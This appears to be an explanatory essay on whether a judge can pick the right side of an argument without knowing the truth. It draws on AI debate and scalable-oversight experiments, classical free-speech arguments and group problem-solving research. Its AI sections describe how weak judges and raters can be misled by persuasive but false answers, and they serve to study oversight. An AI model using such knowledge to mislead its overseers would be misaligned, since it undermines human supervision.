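# The verification problem in contests of argument: can a judge recognise the right side without already knowing the truth?

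## What a judge of an argument can and cannot check

In a contest of argument, two or more sides defend incompatible answers and someone decides between them. Trials, planning inquiries and disputes between scientists before a parliamentary committee all work this way. Since 2018, AI researchers have also staged such contests between AI systems, hoping to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Very often the judge could not have worked out the answer alone. The verification problem is whether, and when, she can still get it right.

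Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close an old road bridge, and two engineers who have read the same inspection report disagree about its safety. One claims that fatigue cracks have weakened the girders so much that a loaded lorry could bring the bridge down. The other claims that the cracks are shallow and stopped growing years ago, and that the bridge will carry its traffic for another decade. The engineers are the contestants, the council is the judge, and the vote to close the bridge or keep it open is the verdict. The vote does not affect whether the bridge is safe. If the council could park a row of lorries on the bridge and measure how far it sags, it would have independent access to the truth, meaning a way to learn the right answer without relying on the contestants. It would then hardly need the engineers to argue. Without such a test, the council has to rely on what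 the engineers tell it.

The verification problem is how a judge with no independent access to the truth can tell from the contest which side is right.

A council that solved this problem could still vote wrongly, because nobody may have argued for the true answer. Suppose one engineer had argued for a weight limit and the other for no limit, while the river was washing the gravel from under a pier. Neither would have argued for the true answer, which was to close the bridge that day. Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by assigning the sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), one person always argued for the correct answer and another for an incorrect one. When sides are not assigned, the true answer can quite often go undefended. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024),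 an AI model allowed to choose which of two answers to defend chose the right one on 88 per cent of questions about a text, 84 per cent of questions without a text and 71 per cent of questions with images. If that model is the judge's only adviser, the judge hears no argument for the right answer on the remaining questions.

The council may also not want the truth. Closing the bridge costs money, and a member whose shop stands at the far end has his own reasons to find the second engineer persuasive. Experiments deal with this by rewarding accuracy. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues finished each contest by putting a probability on each answer, and their score was

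log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. The logarithm makes honesty the best policy. A judge who is 70 per cent sure and says so expects a score of about −0.88 before the penalty for length. If she claims to be 99 per cent sure she expects about −2.0, since each case in which she turns out wrong costs her 6.6 points. The judges' pay did not depend on any of this; they competed on a leaderboard.

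### The answer, the argument and the speaker

When the true side is present and the judge is honest, she may assess the answer itself, the argument for it, or the person who gives it. Some of these are harder to assess than others.

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. For example, anyone can test the combination to a safe by trying it. But nobody can test so directly whether a bridge will stand for ten more years without waiting ten years, and most disputes that reach a judge are more like the question about the bridge.

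A judge can sometimes check an argument for an answer she could not have worked out herself. No council member could have produced the first engineer's analysis, but several could notice that she had used the traffic figures for a different road. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule contains a conflict. Reading the whole schedule is tedious and error-prone, but she can choose one of its J requirements at random, such as a speaker being in a particular room at a particular hour, and compare it with the records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. The check is easy but weak, since with 200 requirements and a single conflict it finds the fault only one time in 200. If an opponent already knows where the conflict is and points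 to it, the organiser can confirm it with the same easy comparison. Much of the hope that people place in contests of argument rests on the idea that a judge who could never find a flaw herself may be able to see it when somebody shows it to her.

A judge may find no flaw in an argument whose conclusion is false. She sees only the premises that the contestants chose to show, and if one of them is false, good inferences can lead to a false conclusion. Checking an argument also doesn't reveal why the speaker believes its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues stress this for AI systems, whose explanations need not describe how they arrived at their answers. They take this as a reason to check the content of an explanation and to stop using it to learn how the system works.

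The council needs no engineering knowledge to judge the speaker. It can ask how many bridges each engineer has inspected, who is paying her, and whether her earlier warnings came true. This is the easiest assessment to make, but also the one least connected to this particular bridge. Experimenters who want to know whether the arguments themselves help therefore try to remove such cues. Michael and colleagues kept the debaters anonymous until a contest was over. They also held back each debater's speech until both had submitted, because the one defending the false answer often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed his side. Judges still took the speaker into account. They usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though they hadn't been told to. This was mostly wise, but at least one debater on the true side had lied on purpose because he thought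 it would help.

### The same problem with AI systems

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from very large quantities of text to produce new text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM that decides which answer or argument is better. It is cheap and fast, and its verdicts agree with people's fairly well overall. But Zhang and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page or its length, or because they wrote it themselves.

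Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People score or rank a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores. RLHF has the same problem as the council, because raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will reward whatever sounds true.

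Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, and OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate*, compared it to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

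Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In most experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the consultant is unreliable and has no opponent. Debate achieves little by beating such a consultant, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own results. The harder test is to compare debate with the same judge answering alone.

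### How to study a judge who does not know the answer

Experimenters can't test whether judges pick the right side without knowing which side is right, so they ask questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. This known answer is the ground truth, and judge accuracy is the share of contests in which the judge picks the side that agrees with it.

The general plan is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) first put it into practice. The AI model is more capable at the task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In simpler versions, an answer key replaces the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive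 Oversight* (2026) applies the plan to people who commission software from an AI system in ordinary language and cannot judge the code they get.

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people to answer exam questions and questions about short stories, but dropped two from the results because they did too well unaided to count as non-experts. One scored 84 per cent on the exam questions, where the rest averaged 57. The second scored 89 per cent on the story questions, against an average of 49. Excluding them was reasonable, but it also makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help doesn't improve people's answers.

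One way to create the gap is to hide information from the judge. OpenAI explained the reasoning in 2018. The researchers cared about debaters with abilities that the judge lacks, but language models could not yet argue well enough to test this, so they settled for debaters with knowledge that the judge lacks. Two programs saw the whole picture of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that they chose to reveal. (Six pixels at random let it name the digit 59.4 per cent of the time.)

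Michael and colleagues did the same with prose. Their debaters could read a science-fiction story, averaging about 27,700 characters, that the judge could not see. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified, so a full round revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of the story. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge did not help, and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also hides the text from the judge, uses as its floor the accuracy of a judge who sees neither the arguments nor the text, and as its ceiling the accuracy of a judge who reads the whole text. A useful contest should raise the judge's accuracy well above that floor.

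How much the experimenters hide from judges matters a good deal. In earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges paid little attention to the debaters because they had learned enough from skimming. But the debates run by Michael and colleagues also differed in other ways, such as having no fixed length.

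The alternative is to let the judge see everything but use a less capable one. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, and before itself, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses a small model to judge stronger ones and in some runs also gives the arguing side a calculator. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the weak judge does the job it would do in training. It is given a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, with or without a critic's objections, and judges whether the answer deserves a reward.

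These designs test different things, and results from one may not carry over to the other. Debaters can close a gap in information by quoting the hidden story, and in a long enough debate they would quote all of it, which is why the score above has a penalty for length. But quoting a proof doesn't help a judge who lacks the skill to follow it. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues call the hidden text an artificial limit and want the gap to come from differences in reasoning and skill as well. Geoffrey Irving, one of the proposers of debate, asked "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

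One problem with the weaker-judge design is that the judge may already know the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked every judge for an answer before the debate began. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges started at 48.5 per cent, about chance, while LLM judges in whom the experimenters had planted no belief started at 79.6 per cent. For such an LLM judge, accuracy after a debate is a poor measure of the debate's effect unless one subtracts its starting accuracy.

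### Questions that nobody can answer

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes the purpose of this work as using language models to "correctly answer factual questions no human could otherwise answer". An experiment with an answer key can only measure accuracy on questions that somebody has already settled, so applying its results to unsettled questions is an extrapolation.

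The need for an answer key also affects which questions researchers ask. Carro and colleagues note that topics on which people hold strong prior beliefs, such as politically divisive ones, often have no agreed answer, so debate experiments mostly leave them out. Sandra Wachter, who studies law and ethics at Oxford, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine, saying that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, which many real questions lack.

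Judge accuracy measures agreement with an answer key, which may itself be wrong. Michael and colleagues found that some of their questions were arguable and some of the official answers were wrong, and they asked judges to guess which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources but did not have domain experts verify them.

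A more serious worry is that unanswered questions may differ in kind from answered ones. Bowman leaves open the possibility that the best argument for a true answer could be too complex for any judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues, whose experiments used systems far from superhuman, likewise say it is a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and judge a superhuman AI's arguments. A method's failures on answered questions are probably better evidence of how it would do on unanswered ones than its successes are. If it misleads judges about a short story, there is little reason to trust it on an open problem in physics, but success on the story, which is an easier test, doesn't show that it would work on the physics problem.

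For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions, each at least two years old, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They built automatic checkers to screen the answers that AI models proposed, hoping that checking would be easier than answering. But to test the checkers, they had to use an exam with known answers. On that exam, the strongest model answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly and judged other models' answers with 65 per cent accuracy. The 65 per cent overstates its skill as a judge, because most of those answers were wrong and a checker that rejected every one would have scored about 80 per cent or more.

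On the exam, 31 and 40 per cent of the answers approved by the two most precise checkers were right. Human reviewers were able to examine the approved answers to 91 of the unsolved questions, and accepted answers to 10 of them. Many of the rejected answers cited references that do not exist. The success rate may be lower only because right answers are scarcer, since a checker with the same error rates then approves more wrong answers for every right one. Nobody knows how scarce right answers to the unsolved questions are.

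Partial knowledge can sometimes replace an answer key. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is based on the observation that a specialist who cannot name the right option on a question spanning several fields can often say with confidence that a particular option is wrong. With enough of these judgments, one can estimate a model's accuracy without anyone supplying a correct answer. The method needs questions with a fixed list of options and specialists who can rule some of them out, so it covers questions that no single expert can answer, but not those about which no expert knows anything.

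## Why the case for open contest needs a judge who can tell who won

Many people trust open argument because they believe the truth tends to win. In 1643 the English Parliament introduced a licensing law for the press. The poet John Milton attacked it a year later in *Areopagitica*, urging Parliament to let Truth and Falsehood fight: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" In *History Speaks*, Solomon reads this as the classic argument for a marketplace of ideas, although Milton describes a fight.

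Further on in the same pamphlet Milton was less confident. To eyes that prejudice and custom have dimmed, he wrote, truth at first looks "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". He also thought that no human being could separate the wheat from the tares, a job he left to the angels at the end of the world. The first remark was an argument against licensing, since a censor who goes by first impressions may well ban the truth. But it applies equally to a reader who goes by first impressions. (Milton's encounter wasn't open to everyone, either. He wanted no toleration for Catholicism.)

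The philosopher John Stuart Mill was more careful. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and its enemies put it down each time. Truth's only advantage, in his view, is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can escape persecution.

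That doubt concerns truths that cannot get a hearing, but Mill also doubted the audience. He thought that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are totally incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only comparatively better. In his view, mankind gets by because people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". *Does free speech create a “marketplace of ideas” that leads to emergence of the truth?* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, remarks that Mill does not mention evidence, but he names both facts and experience in this chapter. Experience matters here because it can give a judge independent access to the truth, as it would if the bridge fell down.

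Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced the market into the case for open contest in 1919. That year the US Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, the convictions of Jacob Abrams and other activists over leaflets against American intervention in revolutionary Russia. Abrams faced twenty years in prison. Holmes had written earlier wartime rulings against speakers, but this time he dissented, after what the ABA Journal describes as a nudge from Judge Learned Hand and other acquaintances. He wrote that the "best test of truth" is the power of a thought to win acceptance in the competition of the market.

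This is a weaker claim than Milton's, since the best available test may still be a poor one. Some readers take it as a definition of truth, so that an idea is true if the market accepts it. Under that definition the judge can never be wrong, even if a bridge collapses after she has voted it safe.

### Four premises

None of the three set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

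1. Someone argues for the true answer.
2. Better reasons exist for the true answer than for its rivals.
3. Its advocates find those reasons and present them.
4. The judge recognises those reasons as better.

So the true answer wins more often than not.

Open debate does most to ensure that someone argues for the true answer, because no censor can stop them. But it can't guarantee that anyone will, as the council found when neither engineer had noticed the gravel washing away. A further problem, Mill thought, is that in the most common kind of dispute each side holds part of the truth. Neither side is then wholly right, and whichever wins, part of the truth is rejected with the loser.

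At a particular date the evidence may favour the wrong side, even if the true answer plausibly has better reasons behind it once all the reasons anyone could ever find are counted. Mill mentions the old theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but for almost three centuries after Copernicus no astronomer could measure this shift. Friedrich Bessel first measured it in 1838. Until then, the missing shift was a respectable reason for thinking that the Earth stood still.

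How well advocates present their reasons depends partly on money. The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox, in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), point out that litigants' resources affect their lawyers' skill and the time those lawyers spend on a case. Popularity matters too. Mill observed that people with unpopular opinions have to speak with great moderation to get a hearing, while defenders of the prevailing opinion can be as abusive as they like.

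Suppose the true side takes part in every dispute, has the better reasons and presents them well. If the judge then decides by tossing a coin, the true side wins only half the time. If she prefers the smoother speaker, it wins only as often as it has the smoother speaker. And if truth looks as unsightly at first as Milton feared, a judge who goes by appearances will reject it more often than not.

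Mill's own example of a judicial disaster fits this pattern. Athens tried Socrates for impiety and corrupting the young, and he spoke in his own defence. Mill thought the tribunal honestly found him guilty, and so condemned the man who "had deserved best of mankind". If Mill was right about Socrates, the court failed to recognise which side had the better case.

A good judge can make up for some bad advocacy, because she may notice that neither side has given her much reason to believe it and decline to decide, but even good advocates can't help a judge who cannot tell who won. A good judge is helpless only when the evidence itself misleads. The case for open contest therefore depends mainly on the premise that the judge can tell who won, which is the premise the classical texts support least. Mill argues that mankind must hold mostly rational opinions, or else human affairs would be in an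 "almost desperate state". But people might have learned those opinions from practical failures, such as bridges that collapsed, rather than from the arguments they heard.

### Does a market need good judges?

Goldman and Cox examined the economic claim that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech, and concluded that it fails. Their conclusion counts against the idea, suggested by Holmes's comparison with a market, that competition may improve beliefs without much skill on the part of believers, just as it improves cars without buyers needing to be engineers.

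One of their reasons is that people misunderstand what a perfectly competitive market maximises. In standard theory, such a market serves buyers' wants efficiently, whatever those wants are. It doesn't maximise the output of any particular good, including truth. If readers would rather pay for flattering stories than accurate ones, an efficient market will supply flattering stories.

Goldman and Cox's other reason is that real markets are imperfect, and the buyer of information has a special handicap. She doesn't know what a message contains until she receives it, and even then may be unable to tell whether it is true. They cite George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. When buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Newspapers could likewise stop producing accurate reporting if it costs more and readers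 can't recognise it.

In some economic models, self-interest leads people to reveal the truth. In one, sellers know the quality of their goods and can choose whether to disclose it. The seller with the best goods gains by disclosing. Buyers then infer that any seller who stays silent has something worse, so the seller with the second-best goods discloses too, and so on until nearly all the sellers have. Goldman and Cox note that this works only if buyers can verify what a seller discloses and someone can punish lying. The judge in a contest of argument often can't verify claims or punish lies.

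A later law article, *The Worst Test of Truth*, adds that fraud and securities rules regulate information more aggressively in markets than elsewhere, on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

Defenders of free speech can accept all this and defend it on other grounds. One writer for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, admits that the market metaphor doesn't explain why belief in a flat Earth never dies out. He proposes instead that free speech is valuable mainly because it shows what people really think. On this view, it is worth knowing that somebody believes the Earth is flat. This seems right, but it no longer defends the contest as a way of finding out the shape of the Earth.

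Mill had already given reasons for open debate that don't depend on anyone judging who won. He thought that people who never hear a true opinion attacked come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it, and may eventually forget what it means. Teachers and learners, he wrote, "go to sleep at their post" once there is no enemy in the field. An attack can wake them up whoever wins the argument. He also argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility, an objection that doesn't depend on the public judging well. His remaining argument, that debate between partly true opinions can supply the truth each one lacks, does need somebody to recognise that truth. Mill expected this of the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", not of the contestants, whom free discussion often makes more sectarian.

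The best defence of open contest is probably the comparison with a censor, who also has to decide which side is right without independent access to the truth, and who then prevents anybody from correcting him. Goldman and Cox themselves grant that the state is not always disinterested and may not be competent. The defence does not depend on economics either. Coase (1974) quotes his fellow economist Aaron Director's remark that people urged free exchange of ideas long before they urged free markets in goods. These are reasons to let the engineers speak, but a council that has heard them both still has to decide what to do about the bridge.

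### What the judge's premise requires

No judge recognises the better reasons every time, so it matters how often she must do so. Call the engineer who wants the bridge closed A, and suppose that either she or her opponent is right. Before the hearing the council gives A some chance of being right, which it can write as odds. A chance of 20 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. If A then looks like the winner, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

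odds after = odds before × P(A looks the winner, given A is right) / P(A looks the winner, given A is wrong)

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a side looks like the winner when it is right than when it is wrong. The judge's premise holds when this ratio is greater than 1.

Suppose that in disputes of this kind A looks like the winner 80 per cent of the time when she is right and 40 per cent of the time when she is wrong. Looking like the winner then doubles the odds that she is right. A council that began at even odds should move to 2 to 1, a chance of 67 per cent. A council that began at 1 to 4 should move to 1 to 2, and should still think she is probably wrong even though she looked like the winner.

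If A appears to lose, the same formula uses the remaining percentages, 20 and 60. Their ratio is one third, so even odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. Her defeat is stronger evidence than her victory because she is persuasive enough to win fairly often when she is wrong.

The table compares this judge with two others, on the assumption that A is right in half of all disputes and that the judge always sides with whoever looks like the winner.

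| A looks the winner when right | A looks the winner when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A is right after she wins | Judge accuracy | Contests that A wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 70% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 33% | 30% | 60% |

When A looks like the winner equally often whether she is right or wrong, the verdict carries no information, and the council should believe what it believed before it heard the engineers. When she looks like the winner more often if she is wrong, the contest does harm. Tossing a coin would make the council right half the time, but following the argument makes it right only 30 per cent of the time. If the council knew this, it could side with the apparent loser and be right 70 per cent of the time.

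The calculation also shows that the classical conclusion, that truth wins more often than not, is too weak. Suppose A is right in 90 per cent of disputes and looks like the winner in 80 per cent of them, whether she is right or wrong. The true side then wins 74 per cent of the contests (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Yet the likelihood ratio is 1, so the outcome gives the judge no evidence about who is right, and a judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with A would be right 90 per cent of the time.

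The formula doesn't require the judge to know the answer already. She only needs to respond differently to right and wrong sides, much as a smoke alarm goes off more often when there is a fire than when there isn't, without understanding fires. Experiments on groups solving problems together suggest that people do respond differently for some kinds of question.

### The judge cannot measure herself

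To find out which row of the table it is in, the council would need past disputes in which it later learned who was right, and it has none of the kind that matter here. A record of its own verdicts would not help, because the last column of the table is the same in every row. The council sees A win 60 per cent of the time whether it is good, useless or worse than useless.

A judge with no ground truth can't check whether her verdict is right, or how accurate she is overall.

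The judge can't rely on feeling convinced, because she wants to know how far to trust that feeling. Mill mocked people who are "certain that it is certain". She could ask two more experts to argue about whether she is a good judge, but then she would have to decide who won that argument. She can test herself on questions with an answer key, as the AI experimenters do with their judges, and hope that she does as well on questions without one. Or she can wait for experience to settle the question, which may take ten years for the bridge.

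Suppose she considers all three rows equally likely. When A is right, the chance that A looks like the winner is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 60 per cent. When A is wrong, it is also 60 per cent, so the ratio is 1 and she should ignore the verdict. If she has some reason to trust her judgement, and gives the first row a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, the two figures become 65 and 55 per cent. A win for A should then raise her confidence that A is right only from 50 to 54 per cent.

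### Refusing to be persuaded

The blogger Scott Alexander defended something close to this conclusion as a rule for everyday life in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in January 2013 and later reposted on Slate Star Codex with slight edits. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they hear a valid proof and still reject its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that this skill would be terrible for most people to have.

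His evidence was his own record as a judge. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in *Ages in Chaos*, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, as did several more rounds. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories all seemed practically proven but could not all be true. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and others to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike.

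This test cleverly avoids the judge's second difficulty because it needs no ground truth. If four incompatible theories each convince a reader, he is wrong about at least three of them, even though he can't say which. But passing the test doesn't show that a reader can recognise the right theory, because a reader convinced by only one of the four would pass even if that one were wrong.

Suppose false theories in some field convince Alexander nine times out of ten. Even if true theories convinced him every time, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so his being convinced would be weak evidence that a theory is true. Alexander concludes that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he had before. So he accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone shows him a brilliant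 argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different, he'll agree that it makes complete sense and not change his mind.

He trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks the average uneducated person should apply it much more widely, since any politician or swindler could otherwise talk them into anything.

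The simplest of several objections is that he overstates his case. He says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the unorthodox historian is right. A likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't justify that, because a theory that had a 1 per cent chance before would still have a 1 per cent chance.

The rule also reduces accuracy whenever the ratio isn't 1. The judge in the first row of the table loses 20 points of accuracy if she ignores the engineers and tosses a coin. Alexander had good evidence that he was a bad judge of ancient history, but someone without such evidence is only guessing that she should stop listening.

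A more serious worry is that the opinion people fall back on may depend on where they happened to grow up. Mill wrote that people trust the infallibility of their own "world", meaning their party, sect or class, and forget that accident decided which world that would be. The same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Alexander partly concedes this when he notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work is the one that sounds weird. People who grew up in those circles would go on believing in astrology if they refused to be persuaded.

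He might answer that he relies on the professors, not on his upbringing. That is a better policy, but it is no longer one of keeping his prior opinion. He is now judging the speakers instead of the arguments, so he faces the problem of how a layman can choose between experts, which Goldman later studied. That may well be easier, but he is still judging a contest and might still be wrong.

Mill also granted, for the sake of argument, that ordinary people may leave difficult objections to specialists. But he replied that somebody still has to state the objections, and the objectors need a chance to show that the specialists' answers are unsatisfactory. Alexander similarly concedes that although people who never learn his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something basic is wrong. So his rule can't apply to everybody.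 The professors he trusts have to settle their disputes by arguing in front of one another, and if they couldn't tell good arguments about the Bronze Age from bad ones either, he would gain nothing by deferring to them.

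## When a correct argument can be seen to be correct

Scott Alexander couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones. He could easily have judged a dispute over whether 391 is prime if one side had pointed out that 17 × 23 = 391. These questions differ in demonstrability, the degree to which someone who didn't find a correct answer can see that it is correct once another person explains it.

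The idea comes from research on groups that have to agree on an answer. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed that a correct answer is demonstrable when four conditions hold:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they meet one.
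4. Members who can solve it have the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others.

A school algebra problem usually meets all four conditions. A committee choosing the best painting in a show fails the first, because its members may not agree on whether skill matters more than originality. The council with the bridge is in between. Everyone accepts that engineering is the right system, but the inspection report may not contain enough to predict the next ten years, and the members may not be able to follow a calculation about metal fatigue.

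### How many members have to be right

Laughlin and Ellis argued that the harder an answer is to demonstrate, the more members must already hold it before the group will adopt it. On a mathematical problem, one correct member is usually enough, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". On a vocabulary question, a correct member tends to need a second member who agrees with her ("truth-supported wins"), because she can't prove on the spot what a word means. On matters of judgment, the position that starts with a majority tends to win.

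The difference is large. Suppose a group has five members, each with the same independent chance of being right at the start.

| Correct members needed | Group is right if each member has a 20% chance | Group is right if each member has a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One (truth wins) | 67% | 99% |
| Two (truth-supported wins) | 26% | 91% |
| Three (majority) | 6% | 68% |

On the harder question, a group of five does worse than one member alone if it follows the majority, but more than three times as well as one member alone if its members can demonstrate answers to each other.

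Real groups follow these patterns only roughly. In *Collective Cognition in Humans*, people tried to reconstruct sentences alone and then in groups. The groups chose the majority's word 129 times and a minority's word 11 times. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, describes an experiment that Thorndike published in 1938, in which groups whose majority already knew the answer got it right only 79 per cent of the time.

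### What an explanation gives the listener

In a well-known puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The correct answer is E and 7. If a friend has chosen E and 4, you can ask her to imagine turning over the 4. A vowel would fit the claim, and a consonant wouldn't violate it, because the claim covers only cards with vowels. So turning over the 4 can't test the claim. You can then ask her to imagine turning over the 7 and finding a vowel. The claim would be false, because that card would have a vowel and an odd number.

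She does not have to take any fact in this explanation on trust. She can work through the short list of cases in her head and see what was wrong with her first answer. She could now explain the puzzle to somebody else.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the puzzle to students, some alone and some in groups of five or six. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, but 75 per cent of the groups did. This is better than "truth wins" predicts, because if 9 per cent of students can solve the puzzle alone, only about 43 per cent of groups of six should contain anyone who can. Some groups must have worked out the answer together, unless they happened to have unusually able members, which is possible with only 20 groups.

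### Arguments or confidence?

The member with the right answer may have won because she sounded sure of herself. In an experiment on pairs solving easy mathematical problems, Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found that when the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted her answer. When she was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted it anyway.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind first. After answering, each student read a printed argument from another participant, without phrases such as "it's obvious". Students who were wrong and read an argument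 for the right answer switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

Those 35 cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the students had already solved the problem and so had little need to judge the argument. A later experiment is closer to the judge's position. It used a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

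Trouche and colleagues showed participants an argument for each answer, and 21 of the 50 who had wrongly said that nobody could tell (42 per cent) changed their minds. The experimenters then gave other people the same two arguments but asked whether a married person was looking at another married person. For this question, "nobody can tell" is the correct answer and the argument for "yes" is invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had said that nobody could tell (4 per cent) gave up that answer. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 11, compared with about 1.1 in the example of Alexander and his cranks. However, this figure depends on a single person in the second group, and the invalid argument was crude because nobody had written it to deceive.

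More than half of the people who started out wrong stayed wrong even after seeing a valid argument. Including the five who were right from the start, 26 of 55 ended with the correct answer. A judge who hears each side only once can easily reject an answer that can be shown to be correct.

Discussion worked better. Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students solve the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. They analysed 11 groups in which someone had solved it alone. All 11 adopted the right answer, and in five of them a single member won over everyone else. In four of the 11, nobody with the right answer was the most confident person in the group. The researchers left out one group that contained a correct member but settled on the wrong answer, because it had argued that widowed people and those in civil unions may be neither married nor unmarried. Its members understood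 the logic but no longer agreed on the system of ideas.

In a further experiment, 151 French ten-year-olds worked on arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it in 14 of 15 cases. Across all the problems, children who had heard the right answer in their group later solved a new version of the problem about as often as children who had heard an adult explain the answer, so they had probably understood it and weren't just deferring to a classmate.

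In a third problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10, because they count buying back the stamp as a loss of €10. Children with the right answer had less success here, persuading only 8 of 13 groups. In four groups, they were less confident on average than the children with a wrong answer, and only one of these groups got it right. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child could add up the sums correctly without being able to say what was wrong with the rival calculation. If so, a listener may need an explanation of her own mistake as well as a proof. It might have helped to start the collector with €100 and track his money after each trade, when he would have €40, €110, €30 and finally €120.

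Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, are more sceptical. They note that few researchers have watched groups directly, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. In their experiments, confidence influenced groups more than correctness did, partly because a member who was the only one with the right answer often kept quiet if unsure of it. Trouche and colleagues reply that in multiple-choice tests some of these members will have guessed, and so could not have demonstrated why their answer was right.

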